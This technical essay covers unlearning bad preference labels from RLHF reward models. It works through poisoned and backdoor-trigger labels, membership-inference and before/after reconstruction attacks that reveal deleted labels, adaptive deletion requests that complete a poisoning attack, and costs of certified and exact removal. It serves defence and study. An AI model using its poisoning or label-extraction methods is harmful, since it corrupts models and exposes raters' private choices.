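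Different kinds of bad label need different relearning data. If all the relearning pairs are label flips, the control may learn to prefer worse answers in general and start to agree with flips left out of the relearning data. If the pairs all favour long answers, the control will soon learn to prefer those too. For a backdoor, it seems better to follow Yoon and colleagues, who relearn on honest pairs that resemble the poisoned ones in form but lack the trigger, then test on prompts that contain it. These pairs can't teach the control what the trigger does, so if the backdoor returns only in the unlearned model, the poisoned labels are the likely source. The test has little power for withdrawn labels that other people's labels support, since the control predicts them anyway.

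### What an attacker could extract

Preference labels could leak a person's individual choices, the fact that they took part, or a taste that runs through many of their choices. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of labels that reveal someone's investment strategy or appetite for risk. It distinguishes protecting a single label from protecting everything one person contributed, which is harder. An attacker who can barely beat chance on one label may still identify a rater from several hundred, just as averaging over 750 images exposed the Gaussian noise hidden in single images.

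An experimenter can test whether a model has learned a preference from its labels by training one model on the labels as given and another on the same labels reversed. Both models see the same texts, so a consistent difference between them has to come from the labels. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) uses this design, with questions about the trained models' favourite animal, to study whether preferences pass from a judge to a model.

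The prompts and answers could also leak, but mainly through the policy, because a reward model outputs a number rather than text. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) prompted open language models with the formatting markers that developers introduce after pretraining. Many of the outputs were copies or near-copies of training examples, though not of preference labels.

Correctly guessing a removed label doesn't prove that the model has kept it. When one of the eight cautious raters in the all-honest example withdrew, the retrained model still gave that person's choice a probability of 78 per cent, down from 80. Only success above the retrained model's level counts as leakage, and here that is about 2 points.

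*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) applies this comparison to reward models. For each preference pair, it takes the expected probability that a model trained on the pair ranks its answers correctly, and subtracts the same probability for a model trained without it. The difference was positive for the great majority of pairs. It should be largest for labels that no other training data supports. If a single poisoned label on a trigger prompt raises the probability from 50 to 95 per cent, the difference is 45 percentage points.

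An unlearned model can leak information about removed labels even when it guesses them less accurately than a retrained model would. Suppose a retrained model would guess 75 per cent of the removed labels correctly and the unlearned model gets only 60 per cent. The unlearned model is then wrong unusually often on those pairs, and an attacker who notices this can infer which labels the provider tried to remove.

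### Membership inference on preference data

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed a membership test for preference pairs. For each answer, they divided its probability under the trained policy by its probability under a reference model, usually the policy from before preference training. Their score for a pair is

score = (ratio for the chosen answer) − (ratio for the rejected answer).

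A high score suggests that the policy was trained on that pair. The researchers used AUC to measure how well the score separated training pairs from other pairs.

Mistral-7B gave an AUC of 0.93 when trained with DPO on pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but 0.52, barely above chance, when trained with PPO. The DPO figure also depended on the task, falling to 0.56 on film reviews, where the policy only had to prefer positive text. After a fifth of one pass through the film review data, the model could tell chosen from rejected answers with over 90 per cent accuracy. It had learned the general rule, which left little reason to memorise particular pairs.

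Other work supports the low figure for PPO. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found a low risk that the policy would memorise the reward model's training data, and judged this risk lower with RLHF than with training directly on preferences. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, with a reward that checked only the final answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions produced a loss gap of 0.16 nats (units of log-probability) between problems in the training data and problems outside it. Reinforcement learning produced a gap below 0.01 nats, probably because the reward never used the worked solutions.

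These results are reassuring about the policy but provide little evidence about the reward model. In PPO, the policy learns from the labels only through the reward model, which trains on them directly, much as a DPO policy does. An attacker with access to the reward model's scores may therefore do much better than the PPO results suggest. Deleting the reward model after training the policy would reduce this risk, but it would also make it impossible to check the reward model later.

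### Comparing the model before and after deletion

Exact deletion can reveal which labels were removed to someone who compares the model before and after. Suppose an observer knows that eight people favoured the cautious answer in the fourteen-label example and that all eight labels remain. The poisoned model's weight of 0.29 gives odds of e^0.29, or 8 to 6. After retraining, the weight is 1.39 and the odds are 8 to 2, so the observer can work out that the provider must have deleted four labels favouring the reckless answer.

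An observer who knows less can still see that the odds rose threefold. If no cautious labels changed, the number of reckless ones fell to a third, but the observer can't tell the actual counts. The number could have fallen from six to two or from three to one, for example.

The leak does little harm if the four labels were an attacker's, but it could matter a great deal to someone who withdrew an honest one. When one of eight cautious raters leaves, the odds fall from 8:2 to 7:2. A colleague who kept the old model, and who knows that she withdrew her data and that two people chose recklessness, can compare it with the published new model and learn how she voted. The old model alone showed only that eight people had favoured caution. Her choice is revealed even though retraining leaves no trace of her label in the new model.

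*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) showed that whole records can leak in this way. The researchers trained simple models, retrained each with one record removed, and tried to reconstruct that record from the change in the weights. The attacker had both sets of weights and some similar public data, but not the training set. On image data sets, including CIFAR-10, the reconstructions closely resembled the deleted pictures. Without any deletion, an ordinary membership test on a linear model did little better than guessing, so deleting the record had created most of the risk.

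The method runs the influence calculation backwards, from the change in the weights to the record. For a linear reward model and a deleted label that preferred A to B, the same reasoning gives approximately

H × (weights before − weights after) = (1 − p) × [ψ(x, A) − ψ(x, B)],

where H is the curvature of the loss on the retained labels, which the attacker estimates from public data, and p is the probability that the old model gave to the label. The right-hand side points from the features of the rejected answer to those of the chosen one. If the attacker already knows the pair, the sign alone reveals the label. Deleting one label for recklessness from the poisoned model changes w from 0.29 to 0.47, so the left-hand side is about −0.58. The negative sign means that the deleted label opposed caution.

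Bertran and colleagues also covered a linear layer trained on fixed features, which is the setup of a reward model when only its final layer is trained. Full networks should be harder to attack. Two training runs with different random orders produce different weights even without a deletion, and these differences could easily hide the effect of one label. Approximate unlearning may reveal more than retraining, because it starts from the old weights and changes them only in response to the deletion request.

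The attacker doesn't always need the weights. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) shows that for one simple kind of classifier, queries before and after a deletion can completely reveal the deleted example. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), researchers extracted deleted text from language models after exact unlearning. They compared the next-word predictions of the models from before and after unlearning and exaggerated the difference, which steered the output towards text that only the older model had been trained on.

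In principle, a user could recover deleted preference labels from the policy's behaviour alone. In the fourteen-label example with β = 0.5, the best policy gives the reckless answer 36 per cent of the time before deletion and 6 per cent afterwards. A user who knew β and that the starting model gave both answers equally often could calculate the two reward weights from these frequencies, then count the deleted labels as before. Real policies only approximate the best one, so the calculation would be less accurate.

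Removing a whole category may leave a visible gap in a single model. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) searched for inputs that would make a retrained classifier as confident as possible in each class. The search still produced high confidence for the remaining classes, so the attacker could identify the missing one. Similarly, if a reward model has no firm preferences on a topic where similar models have strong ones, an attacker might infer that many labels on that topic were withdrawn.

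A provider can make these comparisons less informative by not releasing both versions of the model and by deleting labels in large batches, so that each change in the weights mixes many people's choices. Adding noise to the weights can also bound how much any attacker could infer. Batching makes the person who asked for deletion wait, because the old model stays in use until the next batch.

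## When can removal be certified?

Certified removal comes with a proof that no test can reliably distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one. A provider can get this proof with little computation for one kind of reward model, in which training adjusts only a final layer on top of features that the preference labels never influenced. Researchers have also certified removal from neural networks in which every layer was trained, but those networks were far smaller than modern reward models. The methods also either saved little computation compared with retraining or gave a guarantee that depends on an estimate.

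### What the proof promises

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave the definition that most later work adapts. Let T be any set of models, for instance all those that some test would flag as still containing a removed label. Removal is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every such set,

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ,

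and the same holds with the two models exchanged. The probabilities come from the randomness in training and removal. The number ε limits how far the two can differ, and δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. If both are zero, the removal is exact.

Suppose a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of retrained models as unlearned. At ε = 1, with a negligible δ, it can correctly flag at most 2.7 per cent of unlearned ones, since e^ε is about 2.7. A tester who starts with even odds can never be more than 73 per cent sure that the model was unlearned rather than retrained. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 52.5 per cent. At ε = 10 the odds can rise 22,000-fold, so certification at that level guarantees almost nothing.

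Even ε = 1 can be a weak guarantee if it covers only one record at a time. Before any unlearning, the hidden-noise test by Pawelczyk and colleagues detected 2.8 per cent of the noisy images at the same false-alarm rate, barely more than such a certificate allows. A certificate for the whole forget set is much stronger because it also limits tests that combine evidence from all 750 images.

The definition does not require the unlearned model to perform well. Many later certificates compare the unlearned model with a retrained one that has gone through the same random disturbance. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* that a procedure that returned pure noise would protect the removed data perfectly. The provider therefore has to show separately that the model still works.

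### The Newton step and what it leaves behind

Guo and colleagues' method applies to linear models with a convex loss, meaning one that has no separate valleys for training to get stuck in. For logistic regression the provider minimises

L(w) = sum of the losses on all labels + (λn/2)‖w‖² + b · w,

where n is the number of labels and λ sets the strength of the regularisation penalty. The last term contains b, a list of random numbers that the provider draws before training and keeps secret. Its purpose becomes clear once the removal step has left an error to hide.

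At the trained weights the total slope is zero. Taking out the forget set leaves a slope equal and opposite to what those labels contributed. Newton's method treats the remaining loss as a parabola with the same slope and curvature, and jumps to its lowest point:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹ × (sum of the removed labels' gradients).

H is the curvature of the retained loss at the old weights, and each gradient includes the label's share of the penalty. This is the influence-function calculation, improved by excluding the removed labels from the curvature.

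In the fourteen-label example, w starts at 0.29. Removing the four poisoned labels leaves a loss with a slope of 10 × 0.571 − 8 = −2.29 and a curvature of 10 × 0.571 × 0.429 = 2.45 at that point. The step is 2.29/2.45 = 0.93, which takes w to 1.22. The correct value is 1.39. The step is too small because it uses a fixed curvature, while the curvature of the logistic loss decreases as w rises.

| Update | Weight | Slope of the retained loss | Preference for caution |
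|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | −2.29 | 57% |
| One Newton step for all four labels | 1.22 | −0.28 | 77% |
| A separate step for each label | 1.31 | −0.12 | 79% |
| Two Newton steps for all four labels | 1.38 | −0.01 | 80% |
| Retraining | 1.39 | 0 | 80% |

The gradient residual is the slope that remains after the update. Anyone with the retained labels can calculate it, and a nonzero value shows that the provider did not simply retrain. Its sign also shows which answer the removed labels favoured. A slope of −0.28 means w should still rise, so those labels must have favoured the reckless answer.

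Making the residual small does not solve this. In the trigger example, no honest label covers the prompt, so a retrained model has exactly v = 0. An unlearned model with v = 0.001 would behave almost identically, but the nonzero value would still prove that labels with the trigger had existed.

The random term b hides the residual. Training stops where the slope of everything else cancels b, so under retraining each possible set of final weights corresponds to one value of b. Under unlearning the same weights correspond to a slightly different value, and the two differ by exactly the residual. If the provider draws b from a distribution so broad that a shift of this size changes the probability density by at most a factor of e^ε, no outcome is much likelier under one procedure than under the other. With Gaussian noise, the allowance δ enters as well, and the standard deviation has to be

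c × (bound on the residual) / ε, where δ = 1.5 × e^(−c²/2).

For δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4.

### Why the theorem needs regularisation

The noise depends on a bound that the provider can calculate without retraining. For the removal of m labels at once, Guo and colleagues prove that the residual is at most

4γm²C² / (λ²(n − m)),

where C is the largest gradient that any label can have and γ limits how quickly the curvature changes. The fourteen-label example has no penalty, so λ is zero, the bound is infinite and there is no certificate.

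Without a penalty, the retained loss does not depend on v once the trigger pair's labels are removed, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the Newton step is undefined. With a quadratic penalty of any positive strength, the retained loss depends on v only through the penalty, so one Newton step takes v to exactly 0.

Adding a penalty with λ = 0.1 to the original pair reduces the residual to 0.11. The worst-case bound is 160, which is too loose to be useful. Guo and colleagues also derive a bound from the data, which is 1.1 here. On handwritten digits, they likewise found that the worst-case bound was several orders of magnitude above the data-dependent bound, which was well above the true residual.

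Fourteen labels are too few for either bound to be practical. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, even the tighter bound requires noise that would typically move w by about 1. With 14,000 labels in the same proportions and the same four deletions, that bound falls to 0.0008 and the noise moves w by about a millionth. In a model with a single weight, the noise needed for certification barely changes that weight when the forget set is a tiny share of the data.

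### The reward models that qualify

If a provider freezes the language model and trains only the final layer, the loss on a label that prefers A to B is

−ln σ(w · [ψ(x, A) − ψ(x, B)]).

This is ordinary logistic regression, with the difference between the two answers' features as its input. Guo and colleagues' theorem should apply directly to this reward model if the provider scales the differences to a length of at most 1 and includes the penalty, although they did not test reward models.

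Their closest experiment classified film reviews as positive or negative, using frozen features from the language model RoBERTa. Removing data took 0.07 seconds, compared with 61.5 seconds for retraining. In another experiment, a classifier trained on frozen features from a million photographs of scenes could handle more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 before it needed retraining. Its accuracy was 83.3 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent for a classifier that allowed no removals. The heavier regularisation penalty and added noise cause this five-point loss from the start, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion.

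A provider that trained its reward model without the random term can't add it afterwards. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) analyses a version of the method that avoids this problem by adding noise to the weights after the Newton step instead.

The certificate holds only if the labels were not used to train the features, because the Newton step corrects only the final layer. Most of the reward models described so far, including that of Min and colleagues, do not meet this condition. Even a frozen network does not meet it if the provider took the network from an earlier chat model trained on the same labels.

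Guo and colleagues offer a partial way round this problem. A provider can train the features with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect them, and then certify removal from the final layer. The ε values for the two steps add up. On photographs of house numbers, with a total ε of about 0.1, this method reached 71.2 per cent accuracy, while a network trained with differential privacy throughout reached 22.7 per cent.

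### Thousands of features

Early theory assumed many more labels than weights. The final layer of a reward model based on Llama-3-8B has 4,096 features, so the 15,000 labels that Min and colleagues used come to fewer than four per feature.

*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) covers models whose number of weights grows in proportion to the number of records. It proves that one Newton step followed by noise does not preserve these models' accuracy, even for a single deletion, but that two steps do. Each further step sharply reduces the remaining error. In the fourteen-label example, the second step cut the residual from 0.28 to 0.01.

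A few months later, Pandey and colleagues showed that one step is enough if the noise is Gaussian. The earlier proof used noise whose length grows in proportion to the number of weights. The length of Gaussian noise grows only with the square root of that number, so with 4,096 weights it is about 64 times shorter. In simulations with up to 5,000 weights, the prediction error after one step with the older noise did not shrink as the problem grew, while the error with Gaussian noise fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of weights.

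The meaning of ε changed along with the noise. Pandey and colleagues define certification by comparing two bell curves whose centres lie ε standard deviations apart. At ε = 1, a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate can identify 9.2 per cent of unlearned models, over three times as many as under Guo and colleagues' definition. A provider that reports "ε = 1" therefore has to say which definition it used.

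These results are of limited use against poisoning for two reasons. First, they assume that the records are independent random draws, which an attacker's labels are not, and they allow the guarantee to fail on a small share of data sets. Second, they cover few deletions. The number of deletions must grow more slowly than the cube root of the number of records for Zou and colleagues, and the fourth root for Pandey and colleagues. For 100,000 labels, those roots are about 46 and 18. These figures are only rough guides because they leave out constants and logarithmic factors, but an attacker who poisons 0.3 per cent of the labels leaves 300 to remove.

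*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) certifies a Newton-type method for logistic regression with a suitable penalty, however far apart the original and retrained weights are. The method adds noise shaped to the curvature of the loss. The paper also shows that the two sets of weights are close when the unlearned model predicts the removed data well. Removal should therefore be easy to certify for a withdrawn label that other people's labels support, but hard for a poisoned label that nothing supports.

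### Networks trained throughout

A deep network's loss has many local minima, so retraining without a deleted label could in principle reach a different one, and a Newton step from the old weights isn't guaranteed to find it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, lists several attempts to extend certificates to such losses, including approximate Newton updates and noisy training. One of them, *Langevin Unlearning* (2024), uses noisy gradient descent for both the original training and the removal, and needs fewer removal steps when the training uses more noise.

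According to Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, all earlier certificates of this kind need a smooth loss, and most also need to know how smooth it is, which is impractical to calculate for a modern network. Their own method makes no assumption about the loss. It shrinks the trained weights to a maximum length C₀, then continues training on the retained set, limiting each gradient to a length C₁ and adding Gaussian noise at every step. Because these steps never use the forget set, each one blurs the difference between a model that started with the removed data and one that started without it. After T steps with learning rate η, and without weight decay, the certificate holds if the variance of the noise is

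9 ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁ηT)² / (ε²T).

Ordinary training without noise then repairs the damage. Koloskova and colleagues tested this on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, removing a random tenth of the data at ε = 1. The larger network reached 50 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining. In a more realistic test, they trained a three-layer head on frozen ResNet-18 features. The method saved about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, and on the harder CIFAR-100 it needed 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

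Little of the old model may survive. In one published run, strong regularisation halved every weight at each of the 30 noisy steps, leaving less than a billionth of each weight's original value. The old model could otherwise influence the result only through the gradients calculated during those steps. Accuracy fell almost to zero before ordinary training restored it.

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) gives a general reason for this. The certificate has to hold for any starting weights, including random ones. If a fixed number of steps turned the trained model into an accurate unlearned one, the same steps would have to turn random weights into a similarly accurate model, and the provider would have discovered a faster way to retrain. A certificate of this kind therefore can't guarantee both good accuracy and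 less computation than the best retraining method. By this argument, a provider may be able to get some of the savings that Koloskova and colleagues measured by simply discarding the old model and starting from random weights.

Noise also does more harm as networks grow. If every weight receives noise of the same size, the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. The vector for the 42 million weights that Min and colleagues trained is about 46 times as long as the vector for 20,000 weights. When Dolgova and Stich applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image model, accuracy fell from 88 per cent to below 20 and did not recover in 300 further steps.

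They made two changes. The first adds noise to one block of weights at a time, which disturbs the model less at each step. The second replaces the worst-case distance between starting points with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. With these changes, removing one class of CIFAR-10 images took under a minute instead of 46 minutes and left the model with 83.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.1 per cent for retraining.

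The estimate came from ten pairs of training runs, with and without a set of deleted images. Retraining takes 46 minutes, so the reported minute can't include these runs, though a provider could reuse the estimate for similar requests. The certificate depends on the estimate being accurate. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that poisoned data can move the weights much further than random data, so an estimate based on random deletions would be too low for a poisoned forget set. Dolgova and Stich say that the estimate must be redone when the kind of deletion changes. For poisoned labels, that would mean training without them, which is the retraining that the provider hoped to avoid.

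If the estimate later proves too low, the provider can recalculate ε for the same run without repeating the removal. The certificate would become weaker, but the provider would know by how much.

### How the cost grows with the number of labels

In Guo and colleagues' method, the noise the provider chooses sets a budget. The provider adds each deletion's bound on the residual to a running total, and has to retrain once the total exceeds the budget. The worst-case total grows in proportion to the number of labels deleted if the provider deletes them one at a time and recalculates the curvature each time, but the bound grows with the square of that number if it deletes them in one batch.

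In the small example, removing one label leaves a residual of 0.009, removing four in succession leaves 0.12, and removing four at once leaves 0.28. Removing labels in batches makes it harder to infer individual labels by comparing the models before and after, but it also makes a tight certificate harder to obtain.

Heinzler and colleagues reduce the noise by using a difference between privacy and unlearning. Privacy has to hold for every possible data set. Unlearning compares two models that share the same retained set, so the noise can depend on how firmly that particular set pins down the weights. For the version that adds noise after a Newton step, they bound the error by

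m²L²M / (2n²κ³),

where n is now the number of retained labels, L limits how steep the loss on one label can be, M limits how quickly the curvature changes, and κ is the smallest curvature of the retained loss in any direction. Earlier analyses used only the curvature that the penalty guarantees. If the retained data double it, the provider needs an eighth of the noise. In tests on handwritten digits with a weak penalty, this kept accuracy close to that of retraining, while the older calculation left the classifier guessing.

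A backdoor removes this advantage. If no retained label involves the trigger, the retained data add no curvature in the trigger's direction, and κ is no larger than the penalty alone provides. Strong curvature in other directions doesn't help, because the bound depends on the direction with the least curvature.

*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the amount of noise to the record being removed, so an ordinary record needs less noise than an unusual one. For training with noise, the full proof applies only to ridge regression, a linear model with a squared loss. The paper's depth-estimation experiments use a linear head on frozen features, much like the reward model that qualifies for Guo and colleagues' certificate, but the targets are numbers instead of choices.

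### Requests that depend on the model

The definitions fix the forget set in advance and then consider the randomness of training. Koloskova and colleagues note that their definition covers a series of deletions only if the requests are non-adaptive, meaning that nobody chooses what to delete by looking at earlier models.

Poisoned labels will usually break this condition. Guo and colleagues' proof requires the choice of forget set to be independent of the secret term b. A provider that uses influence functions to find poisoned labels chooses the forget set by studying the trained model, which depends on b, so the choice may depend on b as well. Someone who knew all the training data could even calculate b from the published weights, because b cancels the gradient of the rest of the loss at those weights.

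Gupta and colleagues studied adaptive deletion requests in 2021. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) reports that Gupta's team demonstrated an attack on SISA, which achieves exact unlearning by retraining only parts of a model. Retraining the whole model with fresh randomness removes the dependence on the old noise, but it can't undo the old model's influence on who asked for their data to be deleted.

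Suppose that seven raters favour a cautious answer and five a reckless one, and that an attacker adds four labels for the reckless answer. The published model then ranks the reckless answer higher, by 56 to 44 per cent. Three of the cautious raters dislike the model so much that they withdraw their labels. The provider deletes those three labels and the attacker's four, then retrains on the remaining four cautious and five reckless labels. The deletion is exact, but the attack still succeeds, because the new model ranks the reckless answer higher by the same margin even though most of the twelve honest raters favoured the cautious one.

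### Deletions designed to be expensive

An attacker can also exploit the budget. Marchant and colleagues considered users who contribute slightly altered data with correct labels and later ask for its deletion. They chose the alterations to make each removal use up as much of Guo and colleagues' budget as possible. The table gives the average number of deletions the provider could handle before it had to retrain.

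| Data set | Ordinary data | Data altered by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, all ten | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| Handwritten digits, 3 and 8 only | 132 | 8.2 |
| Pictures of clothing | 119 | 38.9 |
| Movement sensor readings | 42.2 | 9.0 |

The attack hardly changed the models' accuracy, so performance tests would not have exposed it. It worked almost as well when the attacker had only similar data instead of the provider's own. With weak regularisation and little noise, some attacks forced the provider to retrain at the first deletion request. More regularisation and noise allowed more deletions before retraining, but too much of either made the model less accurate.

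The certificate remains valid because the provider retrains whenever the budget runs out, but the attacker eliminates the savings from avoiding retraining. A provider that had promised quick deletion based on ordinary requests could have to retrain every few days, and might be tempted to stop checking the budget.

Preference labels could have this effect even if the text is unchanged. Suppose a reward model gives the honest label for a pair a probability of 95 per cent. That label has a slope of 0.05, while a flipped one has a slope of 0.95, which is 19 times as large. The data-dependent bound grows with the square of the update, so removing the flipped label could use up about 360 times as much of the budget. Guo and colleagues saw something similar with ordinary data, where removing oddly written digits required much larger updates than removing typical ones. The labels that a provider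 most needs to remove are therefore likely to be the ones whose removal is hardest to certify.

### Protecting labels during training

Differential privacy limits the influence of each record before anyone asks for deletion. It requires that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of every set of trained models by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. A model trained this way already meets the definition of certified removal for any single record, so the provider can honour a deletion request without changing the model. Heinzler and colleagues point out that an observer also has no second model to compare with the first.

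For preference data, a provider could protect only the labels and treat the prompts and answers as known. The simplest way is to flip each label at random before training, with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is about 27 per cent at ε = 1. The reward model is trained only on the randomised labels, so it cannot reveal any single true label with much confidence.

This guarantee limits how much the model can differ from one trained on the opposite label, and therefore from one trained on a label chosen by coin toss. It differs from deletion because it doesn't compare the model with one trained without the pair. For someone who withdraws a judgement, the result is closer to having the label scored as a tie than to having it deleted, and it doesn't hide that somebody judged those two answers.

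Flipping labels at random makes preference estimates less precise. If 80 per cent of people prefer the cautious answer, random flips at ε = 1 reduce the recorded share to 64 per cent. The provider knows the flip rate and can correct for it, but needs nearly seven times as many labels to estimate the preference as precisely as without the flips. Adding noise once, to the gradients or the finished weights, usually loses less precision than disturbing every label.

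The protection also weakens as the forget set grows. If the guarantee for one label is ε, the guarantee for a group of k labels is kε. Four poisoned labels at ε = 1 could together change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. To protect four labels jointly at ε = 1 by randomly flipping labels, the provider would need about 100 times the original amount of data. For 300 labels, it would need more than 500,000 times the original amount.

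Adding noise during training has the same problem. When Koloskova and colleagues used differentially private training to cover a whole forget set on CIFAR-100, accuracy never exceeded 20 per cent, even with ε relaxed to 50. Their own method reached 60 per cent at ε = 1. Heinzler and colleagues show that a differentially private model can satisfy a stricter unlearning guarantee than its nominal ε suggests if the retained data strongly constrain the weights. This helps when a few labels are withdrawn, but removing several hundred labels entered by a rater or inserted by an attacker still requires a method that runs when removal is requested.

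## Does retraining the reward model undo the harm?

Retraining a reward model without the bad labels removes their direct influence on its scores, and usually takes far less compute than retraining the policy. But it doesn't change a policy already trained on the old scores, or any models and labels derived from that policy. If an attacker chose which labels to delete, retraining can trigger an attack.

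### What retraining costs

By a common rule of thumb, training a neural network takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word). Min and colleagues trained a reward model with 8 billion weights on 15,000 labels. If a prompt and an answer together come to 500 tokens, one pass over both answers in every pair takes about 7 × 10^17 operations. A modern data-centre chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would do this in about half an hour.

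Published timings are of the same order. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on 20,256 passages in 53 minutes on a single chip. A reward model processes two texts per label, so this corresponds to one pass over about 10,000 labels if the texts are similar in length.

Policy training takes more computation per token than reward model training. Writing an answer, scoring it with the reward model and computing the KL penalty with the starting model each take about two operations per weight, and updating the policy takes six more. If all the models are the same size, that makes 12, compared with six for training the reward model. The policy also keeps writing new answers, whereas the reward model trains only on the labelled ones. A run of 1,000 updates with 512 answers each uses 512,000 answers, but 15,000 labels cover only 30,000.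 On these assumptions, retraining the policy takes about 34 times as much arithmetic as retraining the reward model.

Retraining the reward model from scratch is therefore usually practical for a provider with a single list of bad labels. Exact methods that use less compute matter more if deletion requests arrive every day or the reward model is very large.

### Splitting the labels into shards

*Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The provider divides the data into groups called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs by voting or averaging. To delete a record, the provider retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The deletion is exact because the other models were never trained on the record. With reward models, the provider would average the score gaps between answers, since the raw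 scores of separately trained models can differ by a constant.

Suppose a provider spreads 100,000 labels evenly over 20 shards. To delete one label, it has to retrain on about 5,000 labels instead of 100,000. But if it has to delete 50 labels scattered at random, each shard has a 0.95^50, or 7.7 per cent, chance of containing none of them. On average only 1.5 of the 20 shards are unaffected, so the provider has to retrain on about 92,300 labels. If all 50 labels came from one annotator, and the provider had put each annotator's labels in a single shard, it would retrain on only 4,950.

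Grouping by annotator can also limit the damage before anyone discovers the attack. In the earlier trigger example, the poisoned labels gave the cautious answer a lead of −3, so the model put the probability that the reckless answer is preferred at 95 per cent. If one of 20 models has learned this lead and the others score both answers equally, the average lead is −0.15 and the probability is 54 per cent. An attacker with accounts in many shards would get round this protection.

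A drawback of grouping is that each model learns from fewer people. *Machine Unlearning* also considers grouping people by how likely they are to request deletion, and warns that this could make predictions less fair. People for whom a model works badly may be the most likely to withdraw their data, so this grouping would concentrate them in a few shards.

Within each shard, SISA adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, before each new slice. To delete a record, the provider goes back to the checkpoint from before that record's slice and repeats the training from there. Even with many slices, deleting one random record repeats two thirds of the shard's training on average. This is because each stage trains on all the slices so far, so the last stages take the most compute, and nearly every deletion repeats them.

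### The price of sharding

A model trained on a small shard learns less, and combining many such models recovers only part of the lost accuracy. In *Machine Unlearning*, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by over 5 percentage points even on simple classification tasks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an ordinary classifier had the right answer among its top five guesses 92.9 per cent of the time. Sharding with a majority vote lowered this by 16.1 points on average, and averaging the models' confidence scores instead of taking a vote reduced the drop to 11.8 points.

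The loss was much smaller when the models started from a network already trained on other data. With ten shards, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about 4 points. This is closer to how a reward model is trained, since it starts from a trained language model. But preference data sets can be small, and dividing Min and colleagues' 15,000 labels among 20 models would leave each with 750.

The savings also disappear once the number of deletions exceeds about three times the number of shards, or 60 deletions for 20 shards. Poisoning 0.3 per cent of 100,000 labels would mean 300 deletions, far above this limit. Unless records of who supplied the bad labels place them in a few shards, the provider might as well retrain everything.

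Using 20 reward models also adds computation to policy training, because all of them have to score every answer. In the estimate above, this raises the computation per token from 12 operations per weight to 50, so reducing the computation needed for deletion would roughly quadruple the computation needed for policy training. The provider could train one model to predict the average score, but that model would learn from scores that the deleted labels had influenced, so it would need retraining as well.

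### Removable adapters

Low-rank adaptation, which Min and colleagues used, is a more compact way to keep groups of labels apart, because everything the model learns from the labels goes into added matrices called an adapter. Their adapter has 42 million weights at two bytes each, so it takes up about 84 megabytes. A provider could easily store one adapter per shard and use them all with a single copy of the 8-billion-parameter network.

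When a deletion request arrives, the provider can immediately drop the affected adapter from the average, retrain it without the label, and then put it back. This removes the label's influence completely, as long as the frozen network never learned from that label.

Abdullah X cites two exact unlearning methods that separate data in a similar way. LMEraser divides private data among separately trained prompts, and S3T divides it among adapter components trained in sequence. In any sequential design, if the deleted data was used to train the second component, and the third was trained while the second was active, the data may have influenced both, so the provider has to discard both.

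### Replaying the original training

A provider can also repeat the original run exactly, but without the deleted records. Abdullah X built a system that logs which records are in each small batch, the random seed, the learning rate and the points at which the weights change. To delete records, the system returns to the last checkpoint before any of them appeared. It then repeats the run without needing the deleted text, giving zero weight to the places those records had occupied.

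The replayed models were bit-for-bit identical to those from separate runs with the same blanks. One test deleted a random 5 per cent of the records from the run with 2.8 billion parameters. All 2,775,208,960 parameters matched, and so did the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that updates them. Another test deleted 400 of TOFU's 4,000 examples from a run with Llama-3.2-1B, with the same result.

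This is exact only relative to training that leaves gaps where the deleted records were. When Abdullah X packed the remaining records together to fill the gaps, a smaller model ended up with different weights in all four tests, although it had trained on the same retained data. Leaving the gaps and filling them are both legitimate ways of training without the deleted records, so a provider that promises exact deletion has to specify which one it means. The guarantee also covers only runs on a single chip with fixed software, and only if the provider kept the log and checkpoints from the start.

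Replay saves little time when the deleted records are scattered. In a single pass over the data, one record appears halfway through on average, so deleting it means repeating half the run. With m random records, the expected share of the run to be repeated is about m/(m + 1), which is 98 per cent for 50 records. The 5 per cent deletion took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. If the run passes over the data three times, deleting even one record means repeating 83 per cent of the run on average, because the record first appears somewhere in the first pass.

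The next table shows how much training a provider has to repeat if it trains on 100,000 labels in a single pass and can always start the replay from a checkpoint just before the first deleted label.

| Method | One label | 50 labels from 50 annotators | 50 labels from one annotator |
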